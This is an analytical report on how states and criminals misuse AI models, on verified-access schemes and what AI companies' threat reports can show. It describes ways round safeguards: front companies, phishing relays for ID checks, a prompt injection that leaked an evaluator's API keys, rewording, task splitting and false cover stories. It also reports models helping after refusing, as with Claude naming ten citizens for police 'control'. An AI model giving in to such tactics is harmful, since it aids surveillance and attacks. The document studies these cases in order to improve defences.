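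In October 2026, Anthropic said that for its verified tiers it considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to give access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so a surveillance vendor might well fail the check even if it is based in a supported country.

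Even basic checks would have made things harder for the user in one of Anthropic's cases. The China-based user who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anyone can make that claim in a chat without evidence, but an application requires them to support it with an American company's registration details and somebody's passport or driving licence.

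Anthropic says the US export controls of June 2026 were triggered by a method that Amazon researchers had found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* likewise reports that the government's stated concern was a jailbreak. The controls also covered Mythos 5, although only a small number of trusted partners had it. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic prepared to restore global access to Fable 5 when the government lifted the controls. The government therefore used a law about foreign access to deal with a weakness in a filter, and the episode provides no evidence that a foreign state had passed an identity check.

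### Fronts, borrowed faces and insiders

A state could fairly easily meet the conditions for a small testing firm by registering a company in a supported country, hiring two certified testers, doing one honest job for a client and waiting a year. The testers needn't know who owns the firm. This would cost a few salaries, and the company might make a profit.

A state may not need to create fake credentials, because some attackers have real ones. Two members of the Changsha group that looked for flaws in security products were computing undergraduates. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. An associate of the ShinyHunters criminals claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters,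 among others, to apply for Defense Access, and a record of such rewards would count in an applicant's favour.

Photo checks have a weakness that criminals already exploit. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor that sent victims to fake verification pages, which relayed everything to the real identity check. The victims completed the check with their own documents, and the attackers captured the verified session. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone has used this method to get into a verified AI programme, but a live selfie wouldn't stop it, because the victim's face is real. OpenAI's physical keys protect an approved member's account from thieves, but they don't help if the thief registers a key to an account opened with someone else's face.

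Stealing access from an approved member may be easier than applying for it. The Russian espionage operator that Anthropic banned had abused the normal sign-in process of cloud email services to get into officials' accounts and then registered its own devices with the victims' organisations. An operator with those skills could try the same on a company that has Red Team Access. Anthropic's conditions for that tier seem designed to guard against this, since they include sign-in methods that resist phishing, controls on outgoing network traffic and devices that the organisation manages. But applicants attest to having these controls themselves, so much of the protection depends on their honesty and competence.

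An employee who secretly works for a foreign service is even harder to screen out. This person has a real name, a real job and an account that the employer assigned. Anthropic asks Red Team customers to run background checks, which can find a criminal record but probably not a recent approach from an intelligence officer. After that, the only protection is that someone may notice how the employee uses the model.

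Whether a check justifies looser filters depends on how many bad applicants it stops. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who want help with exploits would misuse it, and that misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking an honest tester. The company should then block anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the answer, which means blocking everyone. Now suppose the company approves 95% of honest applicants and 5% of dishonest ones. The chance that an approved user is dishonest is

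(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 1 in 19,000

and the company can help. But if the dishonest applicants are well-prepared fronts and 80% of them pass, the chance is about 1 in 1,200, hardly better than before. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same check could work well against ordinary criminals and badly against a state.

The calculation leaves out what happens after approval. A limit of 75 users restricts how much work a front company can do. Stored conversations give investigators a chance to catch it, and a ban then deprives the state of a company that took at least a year to prepare, rather than just an email address. The AI provider also has names, addresses and photographs to give to the authorities. The need to replace a company after each ban seems to me the best reason to expect verified access to matter against a state, since even a rich intelligence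 service can't produce credible companies as fast as it can open accounts. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* rightly says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### The search for an unreleased Claude

The best public evidence that restricting access can work comes from the same actor that ran the fake identity checks. Before turning to AI companies, it had stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology companies and asked up to $2.5 million for one collection.

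The actor planted malicious instructions in the system that one AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The system followed them and revealed its credentials, including working API keys for several companies' models. Using similar techniques, the actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, according to Anthropic.

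This is encouraging, but the attackers were criminals in a hurry, and a state could spend months on a single company. Anthropic doesn't explain why each route failed. One likely reason is that a stolen key gives the thief only what its owner can use, and most customers can't use an unreleased model. A Red Team customer's key would be much more useful to a thief, and Anthropic makes those customers turn off ordinary API keys. Each organisation that joins a trusted access programme gives attackers another target, and Anthropic warns that several groups now look for restricted models through these programmes, vendors and outside evaluators.

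### Customers whose conversations the company can't read

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares Anthropic's programme with the know-your-customer rules for banks. Banks check who a customer is, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like, and watch riskier customers more closely. Under zero data retention, an AI company can check who a customer is but has trouble doing the other two.

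Anthropic has tightened and then loosened its data retention rules. *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for its verification programme, excluded organisations with zero data retention. In June 2026, Anthropic also began requiring such organisations to accept data retention if they wanted to use its Mythos-class models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models on those terms. Anthropic then let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention. Members of the verification programme must still accept retention for the programme's models unless their organisation has an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

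These customers had good reasons to object. A hospital, for example, can't send patient records to a company that might read them. But after Anthropic banned the platform that served virologists in unsupported regions, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

Both companies are now trying to detect misuse without reading customers' data, but their designs differ in a way that matters when the customer is a front. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads the records. This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but if the customer is a front, the alert goes to the people running the operation,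 who learn which requests to reword. Anthropic does choose which customers are eligible, and it describes review by the customer as the default, which leaves room for exceptions.

OpenAI's design, Private Safety Processing, sends a warning to OpenAI instead. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related conversations and reports a narrow safety signal without revealing the text. By November, OpenAI required it for customers who wanted to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

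OpenAI's arrangement seems better when the customer may be a front, because the suspect can't simply ignore the alarm. An investigator still has only the alarm, with no conversation to read. That may be enough to ask the customer for an explanation or suspend access, but a competent front will have an explanation ready. I think the strongest tiers should require stored conversations, with few exemptions, because they have few members and those members get the most dangerous help.

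### The people left out and the people who decide

Independent researchers lose the most from these checks, because neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier, although some skilled testers work alone. Applicants to the lower tiers can also be rejected for no clear reason. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company says that Anthropic verified them instantly, while OpenAI rejected them after a successful ID check and its support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. One complaint can't show how common this is, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also withdrew access from some Daybreak Blue members because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

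Defenders in unsupported countries cannot apply for any access tier. A hospital in Iran, for example, may face attackers who used a front or a stolen account to reach a stronger model than the hospital can use. Defenders in supported countries can also have to wait. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, so the Ukrainian ministries that Russian hackers were attacking did not have access.

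Verification also creates dangerous records. Persona, the company that checks IDs for Anthropic, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page doesn't specify how long Persona keeps them. The article also cites a US Government Accountability Office warning about a few vendors holding so much identity data. For a Russian activist who writes about the war, an ID check would attach a legal name and a face to the account.

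Vetting users can also give a government influence over who gets access. The US government takes part in reviewing every applicant for Anthropic's highest security tier and helped to set up the company's biology programme. This is reasonable if the government knows about front organisations that a company couldn't find. But a European power company may then need US government approval to test its own systems with the best tools, and a government can favour its friends. OpenAI's contract terms let approved governments and their contractors use models with reduced refusals for defensive work only. A verified government that used them for offensive operations would be a state-linked operator with official access, and OpenAI would have to be willing to ban it.

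These schemes do little about propaganda. Anthropic and OpenAI verify people for security and biology work because stronger models add dangerous capabilities in those fields, but a propagandist can write tweets with an ordinary account. A company that required a passport before helping with political posts would burden many honest users to catch a few propagandists.

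## What company threat reports can and cannot show

Nearly all the public evidence about state misuse of AI comes from the companies whose defences are in question. They hold the chat records and choose which cases to publish. Outsiders can check whether a fake news site exists, but not how often a model refused to write for it.

### How the companies' reports differ

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes most regularly. It released editions of its AI Threat Tracker in November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. OpenAI published reports in February, June, August and October 2026. Anthropic released three sets of cases in 2025 and the next in September 2026, with some statistics in between. Microsoft, which published the first disclosure jointly with OpenAI in 2024, is also a security company and investigates hackers whichever AI model they use.

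Google has the widest range of sources. Besides activity on its Gemini models, it uses research on the open internet and the work of Mandiant, its business that helps organisations after a break-in, so it can report attacks that involved another company's model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had written an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a login system. Google didn't think they had used Gemini, but had high confidence that they had used some AI model, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

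The September edition was Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy*. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that it included criminals who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Among the state groups, an Iranian-backed group used Gemini to find targets' email addresses and translate bait messages. A China-linked group used Gemini throughout its attacks, and also to write propaganda and research how to pass leaked data anonymously to journalists and influencers. The newest edition, from 16 November, is about attackers who deploy several AI agents that work together with little supervision.

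The table compares OpenAI's June 2026 report, Anthropic's September 2026 report and Google's May 2026 tracker.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where cases start | ChatGPT accounts, matched to public posts | Claude accounts and outside tips | Gemini accounts, break-ins, open research |
| How it describes operators | "Likely" origin, sometimes a type of employer | Numbered groups, often with a level of confidence | "Suspected" or "PRC-nexus" groups with codenames |
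| What outsiders can check | Screenshots of posts | Web domains, internet addresses, malware names | Malware names, tables of standard techniques |
| What it admits about its own model | A partial answer to a surveillance request | Requests that succeeded after rewording, and long periods of compliance | Tricks used against the safeguards, without success rates |

In these reports, the label "PRC-nexus" means that an operator has a connection to China, and it could cover anyone from a military unit to a contractor. The companies also use different names for the same group. Anthropic's GTG-20006 is apparently the group that others call Midnight Blizzard, so anyone who adds up cases across companies may count some operators twice.

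Technical indicators, such as domains and internet addresses, let other investigators test a claim against their own data. One complaint about Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign was that it included none.

Google discloses less than Anthropic about how its model responded. It quotes a prompt in which a hacking group told Gemini to act as an expert in router security, and explains that such stories can get past models' safeguards. It doesn't say how often Gemini complied with such prompts or how many accounts Google disabled.

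### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published dataset, from Guru and colleagues, describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and every stage of an attack from scouting to damage.

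Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, used AI to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a hacked network. The risk score is out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, 35 for the model's possible contribution and 30 for the damage. The average score was 46.8 overall and 56.4 for the accounts that used AI for lateral movement, which was the strongest sign of high risk of any technique.

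The number of techniques used was a poor guide to who was behind an account. The least skilled users tried about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Investigators can no longer treat a wide range of methods as a sign of a state agency, because a novice with a good model may use a similar range.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, since they increasingly asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

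An invented example shows how large that part could be. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 riskier ones use Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches a fifth of each group in the first half, it bans 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so the riskier share is 33%. If in the second half it catches half of the riskier group and a fifth of the low-risk group, it bans 250 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones. The riskier share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

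The scores also depend partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so an update to the classifiers could change the scores. The published results don't separate state-linked operators from criminals, which makes them weak evidence about states in particular.

### Why the dataset can't count what Anthropic missed

The dataset includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse, so the 67.3% is the share of malware writers among those accounts. If malware is easier to detect than, say, research on a phishing target, the share among all attackers is lower.

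Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see, and it could in principle work here. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Applied to misuse, if a company finds a operations, outsiders independently find b, and c appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N ≈ (a × b) / c

If the company finds 30 operations and outsiders find 20, with 10 on both lists, then the company found half of the outsiders' operations. This method estimates that it also found about half of all operations, which makes the total about 60. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Both the company and outsiders are more likely to catch careless operators, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

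Companies don't publish the figures needed for even this rough estimate. Anthropic says that outside tips led it to two of the nine influence operations it reported in September 2026. It doesn't say how many of the other seven were also found independently by outsiders, or how many reports by outsiders led it to no activity on Claude.

### Missing measurements

No company publishes how many requests from state-linked operators its models refused, or what share of those operators' requests were refused. Without these figures, a reader who learns of one refusal can't tell whether the model refused most of an operator's harmful requests or only the clumsiest.

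Company threat reports also omit the time from first misuse to ban, except where a case happens to include dates. For example, Anthropic says that criminals ran attacks using one stolen API key for roughly three weeks, but that case may not be typical. A median across all state-linked cases would be much better evidence of whether bans come early enough to matter.

Nobody reports how many banned operators return. The rate could be high. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group trying to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and completes the text-message check. Another group pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection. A company can count only the returns it recognises, so even if it reported all of them, the figure would be a minimum.

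Published figures offer a starting point for estimating wrongful bans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a safety comparison of AI companies, notes that Anthropic publishes its numbers of bans and appeals. These totals cover every kind of misuse, so an independent reviewer would still need to read a random sample of the investigated cases to see how many bans were mistaken.

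Companies have a fair reason to keep some figures private. An operator that knew bans for a certain kind of work usually took three weeks could finish in two. Publishing a yearly error rate for bans seems less likely to help anyone evade them.

### The operators who don't appear

The published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, because a group that never names its employer, spreads its work over pooled accounts and keeps its most revealing documents offline gives investigators much less to find. The companies also choose which cases to publish, which adds a second bias. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it had identified, and says they "aren't typical misuse". An office that used Claude every day for routine translation might do more harm over a year than some of these operations and still be left out of the report.

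Some governments rarely appear in company threat reports. The nine influence operations that Anthropic reported came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Google Threat Intelligence Group named Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia as sources of propaganda made with AI. Neither list includes the United States.

One explanation is that the US government runs fewer such operations or uses other tools for them. Another is that the way companies find cases makes Chinese operators easier to notice. A Chinese operator has to hide their location to get an account, which can attract attention, while an American contractor can sign up from an office in Virginia with a real name and a company credit card.

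Governments can also be customers of AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses and began to seek defence partnerships. Companies wouldn't list work under these partnerships as misuse in their threat reports, even if people in the targeted country considered it misuse.

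The selection of cases doesn't simply follow American foreign policy. Saudi Arabia is a US partner, and one of Anthropic's nine cases was an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operation impersonated real people and tried to recruit inside Iran.

### Commercial and political interests

OpenAI opens its June 2026 report with its aim of building "democratic AI" and preventing misuse by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", so readers should expect to learn more about misuse by the Chinese government than by the US government. Both Chinese operations in the report also affected OpenAI directly. One criticised data centres, which OpenAI depends on and wants more of, so the company stands to gain if people associate opposition to data centres with China. The other was connected to accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

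OpenAI would probably have written a more alarming report if it had wanted to exaggerate the threat. In the report, the company calls the debate about AI policy legitimate and says the operators exploited concerns that Americans already had. It also rated the operation that targeted it in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found no sign that the false claims had spread beyond X.

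Google's announcement of the November tracker, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes AI Threat Defense, a service Google sells that uses Gemini to protect customers from the kind of attack the tracker describes.

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the analyst firm Forrester, defends AI companies' threat reports against their critics. It compares them to the alerts that companies in one industry share about attacks, and complains that too many organisations treat them as background noise. This is a good reason for a security team to read the reports. A list of malicious domains, for example, can be very useful to that team, but it doesn't show how many operators the AI company missed.

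Publishing a dramatic case can benefit a company by making its model look powerful and its investigators look alert, but it also shows that the model helped an attacker. Admissions that hurt the company, such as Anthropic's account of surveillance work that Claude assisted for many sessions, therefore deserve more trust than claims that a ban came early or that a filter worked.

### Outside checks

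Outsiders have confirmed parts of several cases. All Eyes on Wagner, which gave Anthropic the tip about the radio station in the Central African Republic, independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI found that X had already suspended a set of suspicious accounts on its own. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a technique for spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi that was also used by the Russian espionage operator Anthropic described.

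These checks are strongest for what happened outside the model. Microsoft can examine a victim's infected laptop, and X can examine its own accounts, but neither can establish what Claude or ChatGPT contributed.

Academic and press accounts often add less independent evidence than they seem to. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) concludes that attackers use language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. That conclusion comes from a review of reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it can't be used to check those reports. Similarly, Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* relays Anthropic's own analysis of the 832 accounts.

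### What the law requires companies to report

New disclosure laws will fill few of these gaps, because they focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The main test for misuse is whether it contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack also counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. In the operations Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

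New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but it too is about catastrophic harm. Neither law would normally require a company to report a fake news network, a surveillance system for dissidents or the theft of a ministry's emails.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of cyberattacks and of harmful manipulation, which could include influence operations. But they have to report individual cases only if these are serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights. An operation that helped to swing a European election might qualify, but most of the propaganda described in the companies' reports probably would not, because it reached almost nobody.

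Even a case that meets these tests may not become public. The European reports go to regulators, and California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, although the state is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

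## What happened after a model refused a state-linked operator

The fullest public record of what an operator did after a refusal comes from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, gave ChatGPT an outline of the campaign and later a progress report, so OpenAI could compare both documents with what appeared online.

### The campaign against Takaichi, by date

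In mid-October 2025, after Takaichi publicly criticised the state of human rights in the northern Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT to develop a six-part plan. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about her. They would attack her views on immigration, partly by sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts that seemed to belong to foreign residents. They would also stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and use American tariffs to distract people from relations with China. Finally, they would spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to give any advice, and the user stopped sending requests for a while.

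On 27 October, someone created a YouTube channel and uploaded a video of Takaichi titled "Right-wing Symbiotes". The same day, an account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art, posted cartoons mocking her. It labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI's models don't seem to have made them.

At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish the progress report. The report covered all six parts except Inner Mongolia. It claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October.

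In November, accounts began using a new version of the hashtag that meant the same thing in more natural Japanese. The YouTube channel reposted its video with the old hashtag on 6 November and with the new one on 18 November, so the same people had probably corrected the wording. Some accounts also criticised Takaichi in English after she suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan.

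Hardly anyone saw this content. Most of the tweets and Pixiv posts that OpenAI found had no likes, replies or shares. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, far more than the YouTube video. OpenAI probably missed some posts, because the user reported that the platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days.

### What the refusal achieved

The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but changed little about the campaign. The operators kept five of the six parts, and the refusal can't have delayed them by more than about two weeks. They may have meant to start in late October anyway. Bloomberg Government's headline, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), is accurate, but someone who read only it could easily assume the refusal had stopped the campaign.

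The awkward hashtag is the only visible sign that the refusal may have hindered the operators. ChatGPT would probably have suggested a more natural phrase, and the operators took up to three weeks to find one themselves. So few people were watching that this can't have mattered much.

The refusal shouldn't get credit for the campaign's failure to find an audience, because few of the programme's other posts reached real people either, and the loss of almost 200 accounts is a more obvious cause. The user already had a detailed outline, so ChatGPT could have improved the plan but wasn't needed to come up with it.

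### What OpenAI learned from the open account

The progress report contained a rare hashtag that OpenAI could search for. One X account posted five tweets with the hashtag on 19 November. Its only earlier activity was in January 2025, when it sent nine replies to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li". The replies insulted Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, and accused them of spying. The hashtag therefore linked a campaign against a foreign leader to the harassment of dissidents.

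The user's other requests provided more leads. One described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The description matched a site that OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Another request described how operators had spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023. OpenAI could not check the user's claim that Chinese operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

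If OpenAI had banned the account on the day of the refusal, it would have known about a plan but not whether anyone had carried it out. OpenAI doesn't say that it left the account open on purpose or give the date of the ban. The delay probably did little harm, because the user could gain only editing help from it. Waiting would be much harder to justify with someone writing malware, because each extra answer could become part of an attack.

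### The documented outcomes

The table sorts the main cases by what happened after the refusal. "Reworded" means the operator asked again in different terms, and "partly refused" means the model rejected some requests and helped with related ones.

| What came next | Operator | Company | What the model refused | What the operator did or got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued without the model | User linked to Chinese law enforcement | OpenAI | A plan to smear Takaichi | Ran the campaign by other means |
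| Softened | Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Naming real people as militants | Switched to anonymous sources |
| Unknown | Likely staff of a Chinese contractor | OpenAI | Personal attacks on Li Ying | Not disclosed |
| Reworded | Turkish company with a Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Several requests, some involving political defamation | Continued the project in milder terms |
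| Reworded | User linked to a Chinese police academy | Anthropic | A weekly "stability maintenance" report | Guidance that named ten citizens |
| Partly refused | Two Iranian security units | Anthropic | Open requests for profiling and propaganda | Surveillance software |
| Partly refused | China-based recruiter of informants in Syria | Anthropic | Covert interrogation, fake personas in bulk | Messages, translation and live advice |
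| Split the task | Iranian malware developer | Anthropic | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Parts of malware and phishing pages |
| Split the task | Russian-speaking malware developers | OpenAI | Openly malicious code | Component code |
| False cover story | Hackers connected to China | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Finding weaknesses in a hacked system | Useful advice on attacking it |
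| False cover story | TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state hacking group | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Some help with custom malware | Tried again under several pretexts |

Some of these operators may not have worked for a state. Anthropic named no government client for the Malaysian platform and no state behind the Iranian malware developer. OpenAI connected the Russian-speaking developers to criminal groups. Their cases are still relevant because a state's hackers or propagandists could respond to a refusal in the same ways.

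### Requests that operators softened or may have dropped

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic is the best evidence that a refusal may have protected someone. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, used Claude every day to write material for a local radio station. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group that is thought to have come under Russian foreign intelligence in late 2023. The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

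In a country with armed conflict, a broadcast that calls someone a militant could get that person arrested or killed, so a vague claim is less dangerous to any one individual. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator later added names by hand, which would have taken little time. The operation also kept its audience. Anthropic rated it Category Four on the Breakout Scale because of the daily broadcasts and because local news outlets carried its material.

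The same operator worked around a milder objection. The station scored its employees' articles partly on political loyalty, and used Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept using the scores. An accusation against a named person is harder to disguise this way because it has to include the name.

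Operators who were likely staff of a Chinese contractor asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying and for short, insulting comments to send to his team's X account. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks, but OpenAI doesn't say what the operators did next.

The operators would have had little trouble replacing ChatGPT. An insult takes a few seconds to write, and the X account in the Takaichi case had sent Li nine hostile replies that OpenAI's models apparently didn't write. Refusing keeps OpenAI from contributing to the harassment, but it probably does little to protect Li.

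### Requests that worked after rewording

The Turkish company's platform combined its fake X accounts with voter records for all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, and was designed to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. It also produced fabricated intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and on civil society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. According to Anthropic, the company's operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

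Anthropic says Claude refused or partly refused "at several points", so the operator had to keep negotiating. Negotiating takes time and leaves a record of what the operator first asked for. But describing a fake dossier more mildly doesn't make it less false, and the platform still had its fake accounts and fake news site. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had reached real communities, but it doesn't credit the refusals for this.

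The possible consequences were more serious in a Chinese case. A user whom Anthropic linked to a police academy gave Claude material for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused to process the material. When the user tried again, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The guidance grouped them by the action police should take, such as stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews, or closely monitoring their movements and messages.

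Claude was right to refuse the first time, and its second answer contained everything that made the request harmful. This was an error of judgement by the model that better training could plausibly prevent. Anthropic says it is using the case to develop new safeguards and train its models. But a company can't undo the answer, since the user could copy the ten names and the recommended measures straight into a police document.

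Warnings are even easier to override. In a Russian state media operation, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. An ordinary newspaper editor might also ask for fewer caveats after checking a story, so the instruction looks suspicious only to someone who knows that nobody has checked the claims.

### Help with everything except the worst requests

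In the Iranian case, the most harmful work looked like programming and data analysis. One of the two security units claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic found that Claude, despite its refusals, helped the other unit build a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-time tool, that collected the identities of social media users. That unit's other tools included one for identifying anonymous users of a messaging service.

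Despite its refusals, Claude still helped with profiling. One unit had it analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis singled out 39 accounts belonging to opponents of the government and Iranians abroad. Choosing which critics to watch is a central part of profiling, even when the request is for network analysis. A separate user at the same location as one of the units also used Claude for propaganda, in a system that cloned the voices of three Iranian writers.

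A user who may have been a contractor for Chinese state security tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, and Claude again refused only some of the requests. It declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. But it helped the user find people who might be vulnerable because of money problems or separation from their families, scored them by how approachable they seemed, and advised the user during live conversations. The user also looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

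Claude's help with translation probably mattered more to this user than its refusal to give interrogation advice. The user spoke no Arabic and could not have held these conversations without Claude or another translator. The interrogation advice would have been easier to do without, because the operation was still trying to persuade people to talk.

A partial answer can also leave out what the operator most wants. OpenAI described two users, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, who tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't identify the funders or organisers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model withheld the names or didn't have them. If it didn't have them, a model with better search tools might give a more dangerous answer.

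### Task splitting in cyber operations

Claude refused the Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten. Anthropic reports that the developer got further by dividing projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. The developer, who targeted people inside Iran, used free accounts spread across 16 single-member organisations.

A model can therefore refuse most openly malicious requests while the developer still gets most of what they need. Suppose a developer sends 10 openly malicious requests and 90 that look like normal programming. If the model refuses nine of the 10 and nine of the 90, it has refused 90% of the openly malicious requests, but the developer still has 82 useful answers. These numbers are invented because Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the smaller tasks.

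The Iranian developer ended up with a set of working tools. One program recorded what people typed while they had Telegram open and took screenshots. Other software could copy entire mailboxes from Microsoft 365. Anthropic found that the developer used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run live attacks.

The Russian-speaking developers in OpenAI's October 2025 report also received parts instead of a finished product. ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits and for programs that record keystrokes, but it supplied code for smaller functions, including some that help extract saved passwords. The developers likely put the pieces together elsewhere. OpenAI argues that the pieces weren't inherently malicious, and says it found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the developers abilities they couldn't have obtained from public sources.

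That is a reasonable defence of the model's individual answers, but it doesn't account for the time a developer saves when a model writes and debugs the code, even if every piece is available in public. OpenAI itself describes developers working on the same code over many conversations, which suggests that they found the help worthwhile.

An operator can also divide work between accounts. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with reports of attacks on foreign embassies in South Korea. The overlap fits what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI couldn't itself attribute the accounts. Each account seemed to concentrate on one job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. OpenAI doesn't say that the operators did this to avoid detection, but an investigator who looked at only one account would have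 seen what appeared to be a normal software project.

A group in northern Yemen also split up its work, using Claude over many sessions to write guidance software for rockets and missiles while hiding what the software was for. Anthropic doesn't attribute the group to any government or movement. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

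### False cover stories

Some operators repeat a refused request with a different stated reason. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes hackers connected to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. The hackers then presented the same work as a training exercise, and Gemini gave them information they could use in the attack.

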